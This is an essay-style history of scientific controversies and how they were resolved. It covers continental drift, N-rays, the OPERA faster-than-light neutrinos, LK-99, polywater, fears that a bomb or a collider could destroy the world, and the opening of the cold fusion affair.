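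Burmeister was right. Greenland and Scandinavia are separating at about 2.5 centimetres a year, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener’s Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, so the higher of Koch's two figures was more than 1,200 times too large. The old observers had used a crude method, with the Moon's position as their clock. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* quotes the director of the Danish Geodetic Survey as writing in 1937 that Wegener had overrated the accuracy of the observers' primitive instruments.

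Wegener's dates were also wrong, which made the false measurements seem to confirm his theory. Geologists now think Greenland began to separate from Europe about 55 million years ago. If Wegener had divided his own distance of 1,070 km by that figure, he would have got about 2 centimetres a year, close to the true rate and far too slow to measure at the time.

### The missing force

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. The Earth's rotation pushes floating bodies very slightly toward the equator, and the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun might drag the continents west. He thought that as the Americas moved west, their leading edge had crumpled into the Andes and the other mountains of the Pacific coast.

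In 1924 the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the push toward the equator and the Moon's pull were both far too weak to move continents. The push toward the equator is only a few millionths of a continent's weight. The Moon's pull slows the Earth's rotation, and Jeffreys calculated that a pull strong enough to build mountains would stop the planet turning within about a year.

A rough version of the calculation, using round modern figures, gives a similar answer. Holding up mountains 4 km high takes a pressure of about 10⁸ newtons per square metre, or 1,000 times that of the atmosphere. If the leading edge of the Americas is 15,000 km long and 100 km thick, its area is 1.5 × 10¹² square metres, and the force on it must be

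10⁸ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²⁰ newtons.

That force acts about 5,000 km from the Earth's axis, so its turning effect, or torque, is 7.5 × 10²⁶ newton-metres. The Earth's angular momentum is about 5.9 × 10³³ newton-metre-seconds. Dividing this by the torque gives roughly 8 million seconds, so the Earth would stop rotating in about three months.

Jeffreys had refuted Wegener's explanation of what moved the continents, but he had not shown that they stayed still. He also argued that the Earth's interior was too rigid for continents to move through, since earthquake waves pass through it as they would through a solid. This objection was weaker, because a material can be rigid under a sudden blow and still flow under slow pressure. Wegener had a good example in Scandinavia, which was still rising by a metre a century, some 10,000 years after the melting of the ice sheet that had weighed it down.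 The rock beneath it was evidently flowing, at least vertically.

The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better force in the late 1920s. He suggested that heat from radioactive elements makes the rock of the mantle, the layer below the crust, circulate slowly. According to Oreskes's short history *Continental Drift*, he pictured hot rock rising under the mid-ocean ridges and sinking at the ocean deeps, carrying the continents along as if on a conveyor belt. Jeffreys's calculation did not apply to these currents, because their energy comes from inside the Earth and they need not slow its rotation. But nobody had direct evidence that the currents existed, and Holmes himself warned that an idea invented to fit the requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported it.

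### A long argument

Several people had suggested moving continents before Wegener, and scientists mostly ignored them. Wegmann (1948), in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions*, lists ten or so, starting with Francis Bacon in 1620. The American geologist Frank Taylor published a detailed version in 1910, two years before Wegener, and got much less response. Discover's *Continental Drift* says that Wegener's first papers were also mostly ignored, but no longer by the 1920s. Wegmann, a geologist who worked in Greenland, compared the dispute over drift to the one over Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

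In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. The Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who organised it, thought drift deserved a hearing. *Theory of Continental Drift*, by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, followed in 1928. Its 14 contributors included Wegener, Taylor and John Joly, an Irish scientist who thought the layer under the continents melted from time to time and let them move.

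Some critics in the book made specific objections. In *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement* (Schuchert, 1928), the Yale palaeontologist Charles Schuchert reported that Wegener's fit of the continents left gaps and mismatches of up to 1,500 miles. Joining Newfoundland to Ireland and Brazil to Africa separated Central America from South America by 1,200 miles. He also estimated that the two sides of the Atlantic shared at most 5 percent of their fossil animal species, when a single continent should have given 50 to 75 percent. Even so, Schuchert thought the continents had probably moved horizontally to some extent, though he could not say how far or in what direction.

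Other critics were contemptuous. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at the University of Chicago, quoted a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting everything geologists had learned in 70 years and starting again. The Mountain Mystery's blog post *100 Years of Drift* (2016) also quotes Chamberlin asking whether geology could still call itself a science if such a theory could "run wild".

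Historians often treat the New York meeting as the moment when American geologists turned against drift. In *American Intransigence*, the historian Robert Newman says he thinks the 1928 book mattered far more, and that a few eminent Americans who would not listen to foreigners then ended the theory's chances of acceptance. In 1932, Schuchert and Bailey Willis, another prominent geologist, published a pair of coordinated articles proposing that narrow strips of land like the Isthmus of Panama had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. This explained the fossils without moving the continents. But according to Oreskes, the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, and American geologists accepted the idea anyway.

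### Why opinion differed by country

American geologists were more hostile to drift than European geologists were. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, attributes this to three commitments that American geologists already had. She rejects the usual explanation, that Wegener had no mechanism, because Holmes had offered one and many geologists thought it was right.

The first objection was to Wegener's method. Thomas Chamberlin had taught geologists to consider several working hypotheses and weigh the evidence for each. To his critics, Wegener seemed to have chosen his answer first and then looked for support. The seismologist Harry Reid complained in 1922 that science did not progress by guessing at a cause and deducing the facts from it.

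The second commitment was to a version of isostasy in which the crust is the same thickness everywhere and mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. In the other version, mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is thicker. American surveyors had used the first version to predict small variations in gravity across the United States very accurately. If continents moved and collided, the crust would thicken where they met, so drift seemed to contradict that version.

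Third, continental drift threatened the practice of interpreting the past by the present. Geologists inferred ancient climates by comparing fossils with living animals and plants. If the continents had been arranged differently, animals in the tropics might not have looked tropical, and many of these inferences would be in doubt.

Oreskes is persuasive about why Americans were hostile to drift, but she probably goes too far in calling the missing mechanism a false explanation for its rejection. Holmes published after many geologists had made up their minds, and Jeffreys, who was British and had none of these American commitments, objected mainly to the physics. Americans also disagreed among themselves. Reginald Daly of Harvard defended drift and proposed his own mechanism, in which continents slide downhill on a glassy layer.

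Henry Frankel's four-volume history, *The Continental Drift Controversy*, offers an explanation that applies to more countries. Most geologists specialised in one region and tended to prefer whichever theory solved the problems of the rocks they knew. The marks of the great ice age are in the southern continents, so a South African geologist saw strong evidence for drift on field trips that a geologist in Connecticut knew only from books. This regional specialisation also helps to explain why the same evidence impressed one group and left another unmoved, although both were competent and honest. Alexander du Toit, the most determined defender of drift after Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, was a South African, and his *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) had little effect in North America.

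### What changed minds

New kinds of evidence reopened the question in the 1950s. When lava cools, iron minerals in it become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is level at the equator and vertical at the poles. The tilt in an old rock therefore shows the latitude where it formed:

tan I = 2 tan λ

Here I is the angle of tilt and λ is the latitude. A rock whose magnetism is tilted at 49 degrees, for example, formed about 30 degrees from the equator.

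British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles, so the continents, the poles or both must have moved. Many geophysicists preferred to think that only the poles had moved. In that case, rocks of the same age should point to the same pole on every continent, but by the late 1950s measurements from India and Australia showed that they did not. This was strong evidence that moving poles were not the whole explanation. Many geologists remained unconvinced, since a rock's magnetism can change after it forms.

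Around 1960 Harry Hess revived a version of Holmes's idea. He proposed that ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, spreads outward and sinks at the deep trenches. Robert Dietz named this process "sea-floor spreading" in 1961. The hypothesis answered the objection that continents could not plough through solid ocean floor, because the floor moves with them, but it did not yet rule anything out.

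Geophysicists had meanwhile learned that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge pointed out that, if Hess was right, the sea floor should have recorded these reversals in stripes parallel to the ridges, with the same pattern on both sides. If the floor on each side moves away from the ridge at 4 centimetres a year, rock that formed at the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should now be 31 km from the ridge. The Canadian Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

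Ships soon collected the data to test this. In 1966 scientists at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, where most had doubted drift, published magnetic profiles from a ridge south of Iceland and another in the South Pacific. The pattern on one side of each ridge closely mirrored the pattern on the other. Neither a sunken continent nor an ocean floor dating from the Earth's early history would produce this symmetry, so the result ruled out the two main alternatives to drift. The profiles also showed that the sea floor was moving at a few centimetres a year.

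In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates rotating on a sphere, the theory now called plate tectonics. Trefil points out in geologists' defence that most of them accepted it within a few years. Jeffreys had still not accepted it when he died in 1989.

In August 1967, traditional geology had still not settled whether the continents had drifted. That month, 114 scientists met at Gander, Newfoundland, to compare the rocks on the two sides of the North Atlantic. *Geology along the North Atlantic*, a report of the meeting, gives their informal conclusion that most of the evidence supported drift but did not prove it.

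### Whether anyone could have settled it sooner

Wegener proposed to test drift by measuring longitudes repeatedly, but the measurements of his time could refute only the speeds he predicted, not drift itself. By 1942 the Paris observatory had compared 20 years of radio time signals and found that North America was receding from Europe by perhaps 15 centimetres a year. Its director noted that this was far from the metres and tens of metres that Wegener had predicted. Radio time signals were then accurate to about a hundredth of a second, or roughly 3 metres of longitude at the latitude of Paris, and the Atlantic takes more than a century to widen by that much. Geologists would have been wrong to take the measurements as evidence against drift, although Wegener had encouraged this mistake by presenting them as the test.

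Comparing rocks was fairly cheap, and in 1923 an American foundation, the Carnegie Institution of Washington, paid for du Toit to spend several months doing it in South America. He found many close matches with the rocks of South Africa. But similar rocks can form in separate places, and opponents could always raise that objection. The fit of the continents was also too flexible to be decisive. Wegmann found that supporters of drift had placed the same Greenland fjord at points as much as 1,300 km apart, and that some biologists moved Greenland around to explain how animals had spread.

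A magnetic test of continental drift was conceivable well before the 1950s. In 1926, the Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested that the magnetism of old lavas might show whether continents had moved. The test would have required little more than some expeditions and a few years of laboratory work. However, most sedimentary rocks were too weakly magnetic for the instruments of the time to measure, and nobody knew whether the Earth's magnetic field had always lined up with its axis, so results from the 1930s would probably have persuaded fewer people than those of the 1950s did.

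Wegmann recognised in 1948 that the sea floor was the best place to look. Until someone found out whether a piece of continent lay under the Atlantic, he wrote, everybody could answer "according to his own temper and pleasure". But surveying the sea floor took ocean-going ships and towed magnetometers, which engineers developed from wartime submarine detectors. The US Navy paid for much of this work after the war because it wanted the data for military purposes. No geology department could have afforded it, and a government probably would not have spent so much in 1930 to settle a dispute about fossils.

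### Were the geologists unreasonable?

Wegener's critics had good grounds for rejecting much of what he said. The forces he proposed were far too weak, his speeds were badly wrong, and the continents on his map did not fit together as neatly as he claimed. In 1968 Chester Longwell, a Yale geologist who had contributed to the 1928 book, conceded that the supporters of drift might have been right but said they had "based most of their case on the wrong reasons". That is a fair criticism of the arguments about longitudes and tides, but not of those about fossils, the ice age and matching rocks, which geologists now explain much as Wegener did. Longwell also said, wrongly, that the supporters had been unable to imagine a mechanism. Holmes had imagined one.

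The critics were less fair in comparing drift with its rivals. By the 1920s, the theory that mountains form because the Earth cools and shrinks was in serious trouble because it had left out the heat from radioactivity. Sunken land bridges conflicted with isostasy. *Plate tectonics* (Oreskes, 2011) recounts that Daly complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Geologists who demanded a mechanism from Wegener accepted the narrow land bridges of Schuchert and Willis without a better-supported mechanism.

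A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have called drift unproven and probably wrong in its details, but not absurd. Schuchert came close to this view when he conceded that the continents had moved somewhat, as did Longwell in 1926, when he wrote that the theory promised to solve some troublesome puzzles. The American critics' mistake was to treat a case against Wegener's version as a case against any movement.

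Their contempt probably discouraged young Americans from working on drift, and it may be one reason the British led the magnetic work of the 1950s. But it is unlikely to have delayed the answer by anything like 40 years, because the ships and instruments that settled the matter did not exist for the first 30.

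## Physics claims settled quickly by a test or a calculation

Geologists had to wait for the Navy's ships before they could settle continental drift. Physicists have refuted some equally startling claims within a year or two, and one within a month, because the equipment to test them already existed. They have also answered a few warnings of global catastrophe by calculation, because nobody could safely try the experiment.

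### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, reported a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier, so another invisible radiation seemed plausible. Blondlot detected N-rays by eye in a dark room, where they supposedly made a faint spark or a strip of phosphorescent paint glow slightly brighter. Other French scientists soon reported N-rays coming from muscles, nerves and the brain. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) gives the number of original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906 as 176.

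Many physicists, especially in Britain and Germany, could not see the rays. Blondlot and his supporters replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough, an excuse that could explain any failure to see them. The American physicist Robert Wood, who had also seen nothing in his own laboratory, went to Nancy in the summer of 1904 and tested the people who said they could see the rays. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, by the psychologist Terence Hines, reprints the letter in which Wood described the visit.

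Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he located the spectrum's bright points by moving a thin painted line across it. Wood took the prism away in the dark, and the observers went on finding the bright points in the same places. He then asked them to tell from the spectrum whether he had set the prism facing left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would be wrong all three times one time in eight, while someone who could see the rays well enough to be right 95 percent of the time would do so about one time in 8,000.

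One of them also said he could read a dimly lit clock better with a steel file near his eyes, because steel gave off N-rays. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the clock looked just as clear to the observer.

*Nature* published Wood's letter on 29 September 1904. Within months, almost nobody believed in N-rays, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*. Blondlot never stopped believing in them. The journal *Revue Scientifique* proposed giving him sealed boxes, some containing lead and others tempered steel, and asking him which were giving off rays. He refused because the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", as The Spectator quotes him. His agreement hardly mattered by then, because Wood had used Blondlot's own laboratory and observers, so nobody could blame the result on foreign observers' poor eyesight.

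### Neutrinos faster than light

The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. Light would make the trip in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would, with an uncertainty of about 10 billionths. If this was right, Einstein's theory of relativity was wrong. The team had looked for a mistake for months, and it asked other physicists to help find one.

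Physicists already had some evidence against the result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and detectors on Earth caught some of its neutrinos. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to beat light by about 25 parts in a million. At that rate the star's neutrinos would have arrived

168,000 years × 0.000025 ≈ 4.2 years

before its light, but they arrived only about three hours before it. This did not settle the matter, because the star's neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, and the speed might depend on energy. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow then calculated that neutrinos as fast and energetic as OPERA's should lose much of their energy on the way by throwing off electrons and positrons. ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, was receiving the same beam, and its neutrinos had lost no energy.

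In November the OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result. That ruled out a suspected error in matching the arrival times to long pulses, but not an error in the clocks. In February 2012 the team announced that an optical cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver had been loose. The fault delayed the signal and made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 billionths of a second too early. A clock that ran slightly fast had hidden part of the error.

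In March the ICARUS team reported the arrival times of seven neutrinos from the short pulses. On average they arrived within a billionth of a second of when light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 billionths. By June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had timed neutrinos from a new set of pulses, and all found that they were not travelling faster than light.

Price recalls a physicist friend who thought the report of faster-than-light neutrinos was more likely to be true than Andrea Rossi's claim to have a cold fusion reactor, because respectable scientists had done the neutrino work. Price thought it was less likely, because it contradicted relativity, while the reactor needed only an unnoticed way of releasing energy that everyone agreed was there. The friend was right that the scientists were careful and honest, but a loose cable had distorted their measurement.

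### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a group in South Korea posted two papers online claiming that a grey-black material they called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and every known example works only when it is very cold or under enormous pressure. The group reported that LK-99's resistance fell abruptly at about 105 °C, and released a video of a small piece partly floating above a magnet, as superconductors can.

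The recipe in the papers required compounds of lead, copper, sulphur and phosphorus, and a furnace at 925 °C, which hundreds of laboratories had. Within days, professional groups in several countries and some amateurs were making the material, and one amateur broadcast his attempt live. Some early results looked encouraging, including a computer simulation that suggested the material's electrons might behave in a way linked to superconductivity. But the simulation modelled an idealised crystal, so it could not show what was in the Korean samples.

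The LK-99 recipe left over copper and sulphur, which combine into copper sulphide. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who had worked with copper sulphide, recognised the temperature in the Korean papers, because copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C and its resistance drops sharply. On 8 August a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported measurements of copper sulphide alone and of LK-99 containing it. The resistance of both fell steeply near that temperature, but to a small value rather than zero.

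Researchers in Beijing showed that ordinary magnetism could make a flake tilt up over a magnet with one edge still touching, as in the video. In mid-August a team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew crystals of the material without copper sulphide and found that they hardly conducted electricity.

The episode took less than four weeks. The Korean group did not withdraw its claim, and later that year a committee of Korean specialists reported finding no evidence of superconductivity.

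### Polywater

Polywater took much longer to settle. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet scientist in the provincial city of Kostroma, found that water vapour condensing in very thin glass or quartz tubes formed a strange liquid. Boris Deryagin, a leading chemist in Moscow, took up the work and reported that the liquid was denser and much thicker than water, froze far below 0 °C and boiled far above 100 °C. Western scientists began to pay attention after he lectured in England in 1966. In 1969 an American group published the liquid's infrared spectrum, a record of the wavelengths it absorbed, which did not match water's. The group proposed that water molecules had linked into long chains, and named the substance polywater.

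Critics suspected contamination almost from the start. But many laboratories had little more liquid than a column one centimetre long in a tube a hundredth of a millimetre wide, which weighs less than a millionth of a gram. That was too little for an ordinary chemical analysis. The liquid also formed in only some of the tubes, so a laboratory that failed to make it could not tell whether the effect was not real or its tubes were unsuitable.

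Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories and Sergio Porto settled most of the question with instruments that could analyse tiny specimens. In 1970 they reported that their polywater was heavily contaminated with sodium, potassium, chloride and other impurities. Rousseau then collected sweat from his shirt after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum closely resembled polywater's. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the strange properties.

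Polywater also prompted a warning of catastrophe in 1969, when F. J. Donahoe, a scientist at a Pennsylvania college, wrote to *Nature* that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, an escaped drop might convert the oceans into it. He urged researchers to treat it like a deadly virus. His warning could be answered well without knowing what polywater was. Water has been in contact with quartz sand for billions of years, so if quartz could start such a conversion, it would have done so long ago.

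### What made a test cheap and decisive

| Claim | Time to an answer | What a test had to show | What slowed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | About 18 months | Observers lose the spectrum when someone removes the prism | Only the believers could see the effect |
| OPERA neutrinos | 6 to 9 months | Neutrinos arrive 60 billionths of a second early | Few laboratories had the beam and the clocks |
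| LK-99 | Under 4 weeks | A pure sample has zero resistance | Almost nothing |
| Polywater | About 9 years | A clean sample still behaves strangely | Samples too small to analyse |

Claimants help most by making a prediction that could plainly fail. OPERA's claim came with a number and an uncertainty, so an accurate timing measurement at ICARUS could contradict it. Blondlot said his rays made things look slightly brighter to people with sensitive enough eyes, and Wood had to turn that into a sharper prediction, that removing the prism would remove the spectrum. Wood thought an experimenter could have settled the matter in a day by photographing the rays through wet and dry screens without knowing which was which, and he found it odd that nobody in Nancy had tried anything similar in a year.

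How many laboratories can try to reproduce a result depends on the equipment and material required. If each laboratory has an even chance of producing a real effect, ten working independently will all miss it only about once in 1,000 times. This is why the LK-99 superconductivity claim was rejected so quickly, and why a recipe that anyone can follow is more useful than a demonstration. But ten failures are little more evidence than one if every laboratory lacks the same unpublished ingredient, as defenders of cold fusion said of the failed attempts in 1989.

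Claims are also settled faster when researchers gain by answering them. The first group to confirm LK-99 could have expected a Nobel Prize, and the first to find an ordinary explanation for it would have made the news. ICARUS physicists had a publishable result whether or not their neutrinos travelled faster than light. Under the earlier model of silence, experts in such cases are very likely to confirm a true claim and refute a false one, so a claim rarely goes unanswered for long.

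Whether the proponents accept the result matters less. The OPERA team found and published its own mistake, so the dispute ended quickly and on fairly friendly terms, though the team's two leaders resigned. Blondlot and the Korean group never conceded, and their claims collapsed at least as completely. A stubborn proponent can delay an answer only when other people depend on his samples, apparatus or eyesight.

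### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to the small group planning the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could test this by trying it. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, the group's expert on nuclear reactions, later said he had not believed it "from the first minute", but he checked the calculation anyway. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions.

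Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and they reported the answer in LA-602. Fire spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, nuclei gain energy by fusing, while electrons lose it by giving off radiation that escapes. Both rates rise with the square of the air's density, so which one is larger depends mainly on temperature. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen fused about as readily as it conceivably could, and still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

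At about 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But that is around 1,000 times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb, and heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy by colliding with particles of light, which the 1.6 figure does not include. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

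LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, but the physicists had done enough of the calculation before the test to satisfy themselves. Accounts differ on how sure they were. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible". LA-602 fits Bethe's account better, since it compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no odds. But the government kept the report secret until 1973, so outsiders could not check it for mistakes for 27 years.

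### Cosmic rays and colliders

In 1999 newspapers reported that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to report on the danger. The committee also considered whether a collision might disturb the vacuum of space. If the vacuum is not in its lowest possible energy state, a disturbance could start a bubble of new vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

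Most of the report was about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might pull in nearby nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, eventually converting the whole planet.

The main reply to all three fears was that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often harder than any collider can. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, did the count for CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of sufficient energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age is about 1.4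 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lives. Cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) separately counts 6 × 10²² cosmic-ray collisions, which differs from the count behind that estimate by less than a factor of two, too little to affect the argument.

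The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so anything the collision creates flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider two beams meet head on, and a new particle could be left moving slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. For RHIC, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and, if dangerous, blow them up. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The three physicists used this to calculate a chance of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

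The safety argument for black holes was longer. Under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, the LHC is far too weak to make one. It could make one only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. Any black hole it made should evaporate almost at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Nearly all physicists accept this prediction, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to confirm it.

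If the black holes were stable after all, most of them would have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays and would now contain billions of them, with no visible effect. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano showed that stable, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. Astronomers have observed white dwarfs that are far older than they could be if such fast-growing black holes existed.

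### When the safety argument may be wrong

An earlier example showed how a risk that scientists calculate at one in a billion can really be about one in a million, if their calculation might contain an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the general rule as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for an LHC black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake in the argument.

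Ord and colleagues give some idea of how common mistakes are. One analysis of a medical database suggests that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all checked as carefully as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the RHIC strangelet argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives an overall chance of error of about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk of disaster.

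In March 1954, the laboratory that had produced LA-602 tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react in the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error that large would have eliminated LA-602's safety margin of 1.6, but only at a temperature no bomb could reach, and Konopinski and his colleagues had already assumed that fusion would occur at close to its fastest possible rate.

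In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the RHIC argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. They repaired the argument using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early in the universe's history, and the Earth formed fairly late. This gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than before, but RHIC had by then run for five years on the faulty argument. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Giddings and Mangano's white dwarf argument, since people here would survive to notice if a black hole consumed a distant star. It does apply to a bubble of new vacuum, which would leave no observers anywhere.

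Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If a society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be under 0.15 percent. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume it was that low without a further argument, and concluded that the current safety report should not be the final word.

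Ord and colleagues are right that a reported risk of almost zero should not be taken literally, but 0.15 percent is probably too high for the case they chose. Even if the safety report were mistaken, a collider would be dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of the right size and the black holes survived, lost their charge and grew quickly, yet left white dwarfs intact. Physicists had reasons outside the report to doubt each of these conditions. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the formula just as easily to worry about dropping a pencil. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is as likely to end the world as dropping it. Colliders deserved a report because there was a proposed mechanism for harm.

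### Several arguments instead of one

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for giving several reasons for safety, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Suppose three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But if there were even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared mistake that invalidates all three, it would account for nearly all of the remaining risk, and a fourth argument open to the same mistake would hardly help.

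The black hole arguments overlap in one place, and the overlap strengthens the case that the LHC is safe. A black hole would lose its charge by much the same physics that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. A stable black hole would then stay charged, and the Earth and Sun would have been trapping black holes made by cosmic rays all along without being destroyed. The white dwarf argument relies on observed stars and on how matter falls into a black hole, and hardly at all on Hawking's theory.

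*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the LHC in court, takes a less favourable view of the changing arguments. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on evaporation. In the 2008 report, Ellis and colleagues still defended evaporation but added an argument from cosmic rays in case it failed, so it is somewhat unfair to suspect that the conclusion came first. The study's criticism of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee is stronger. The committee called the 2008 report "proof" and said it excluded any possibility of danger, but Giddings and Mangano had claimed less than that, and their case depended on eight particular white dwarfs.

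It also matters who does the checking. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. The physicist Adrian Kent had objected in 2000 that bounding the risk of catastrophe at 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life still allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and that no laboratory could run an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone built the machine. Ord and colleagues suggested having one team assess the danger and another argue that it was real.

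Even so, the collider physicists publicly answered a fear most of them thought absurd, in enough detail for critics to find the mistakes. They could do so because the fear concerned a particular process in a field with well-tested laws, whereas AI researchers, as AI Impacts points out, have no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction. AI Impacts also notes that the Brookhaven physicists' review appeared only about a year before RHIC started, and apparently only because of the unexpected publicity.

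## Cold fusion

Cold fusion looked as easy to settle as LK-99. The apparatus was cheap, hundreds of laboratories could build something like it, and the first group to confirm the claim would have become famous. Most physicists rejected it within months of its announcement in March 1989. But a small group of researchers still disputes that verdict 37 years later, and in the past decade Google and several governments have funded new experiments.

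### The announcement

Martin Fleischmann, one of the leading electrochemists of his day, and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah announced their results at a press conference on 23 March 1989. They feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, would publish first. Fleischmann had asked a family friend, the Financial Times journalist Clive Cookson, for advice, and Cookson told him not to hold the press conference.

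Physics Today (1989) described the apparatus as something one might find in a freshman chemistry laboratory. It was a glass jar of heavy water with a thin palladium rod in the middle and platinum wires around it. Heavy water contains deuterium, whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. An electric current splits the water, and the deuterium soaks into the palladium. Fleischmann and Pons said the jar gave off about four times as much heat as it should have, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

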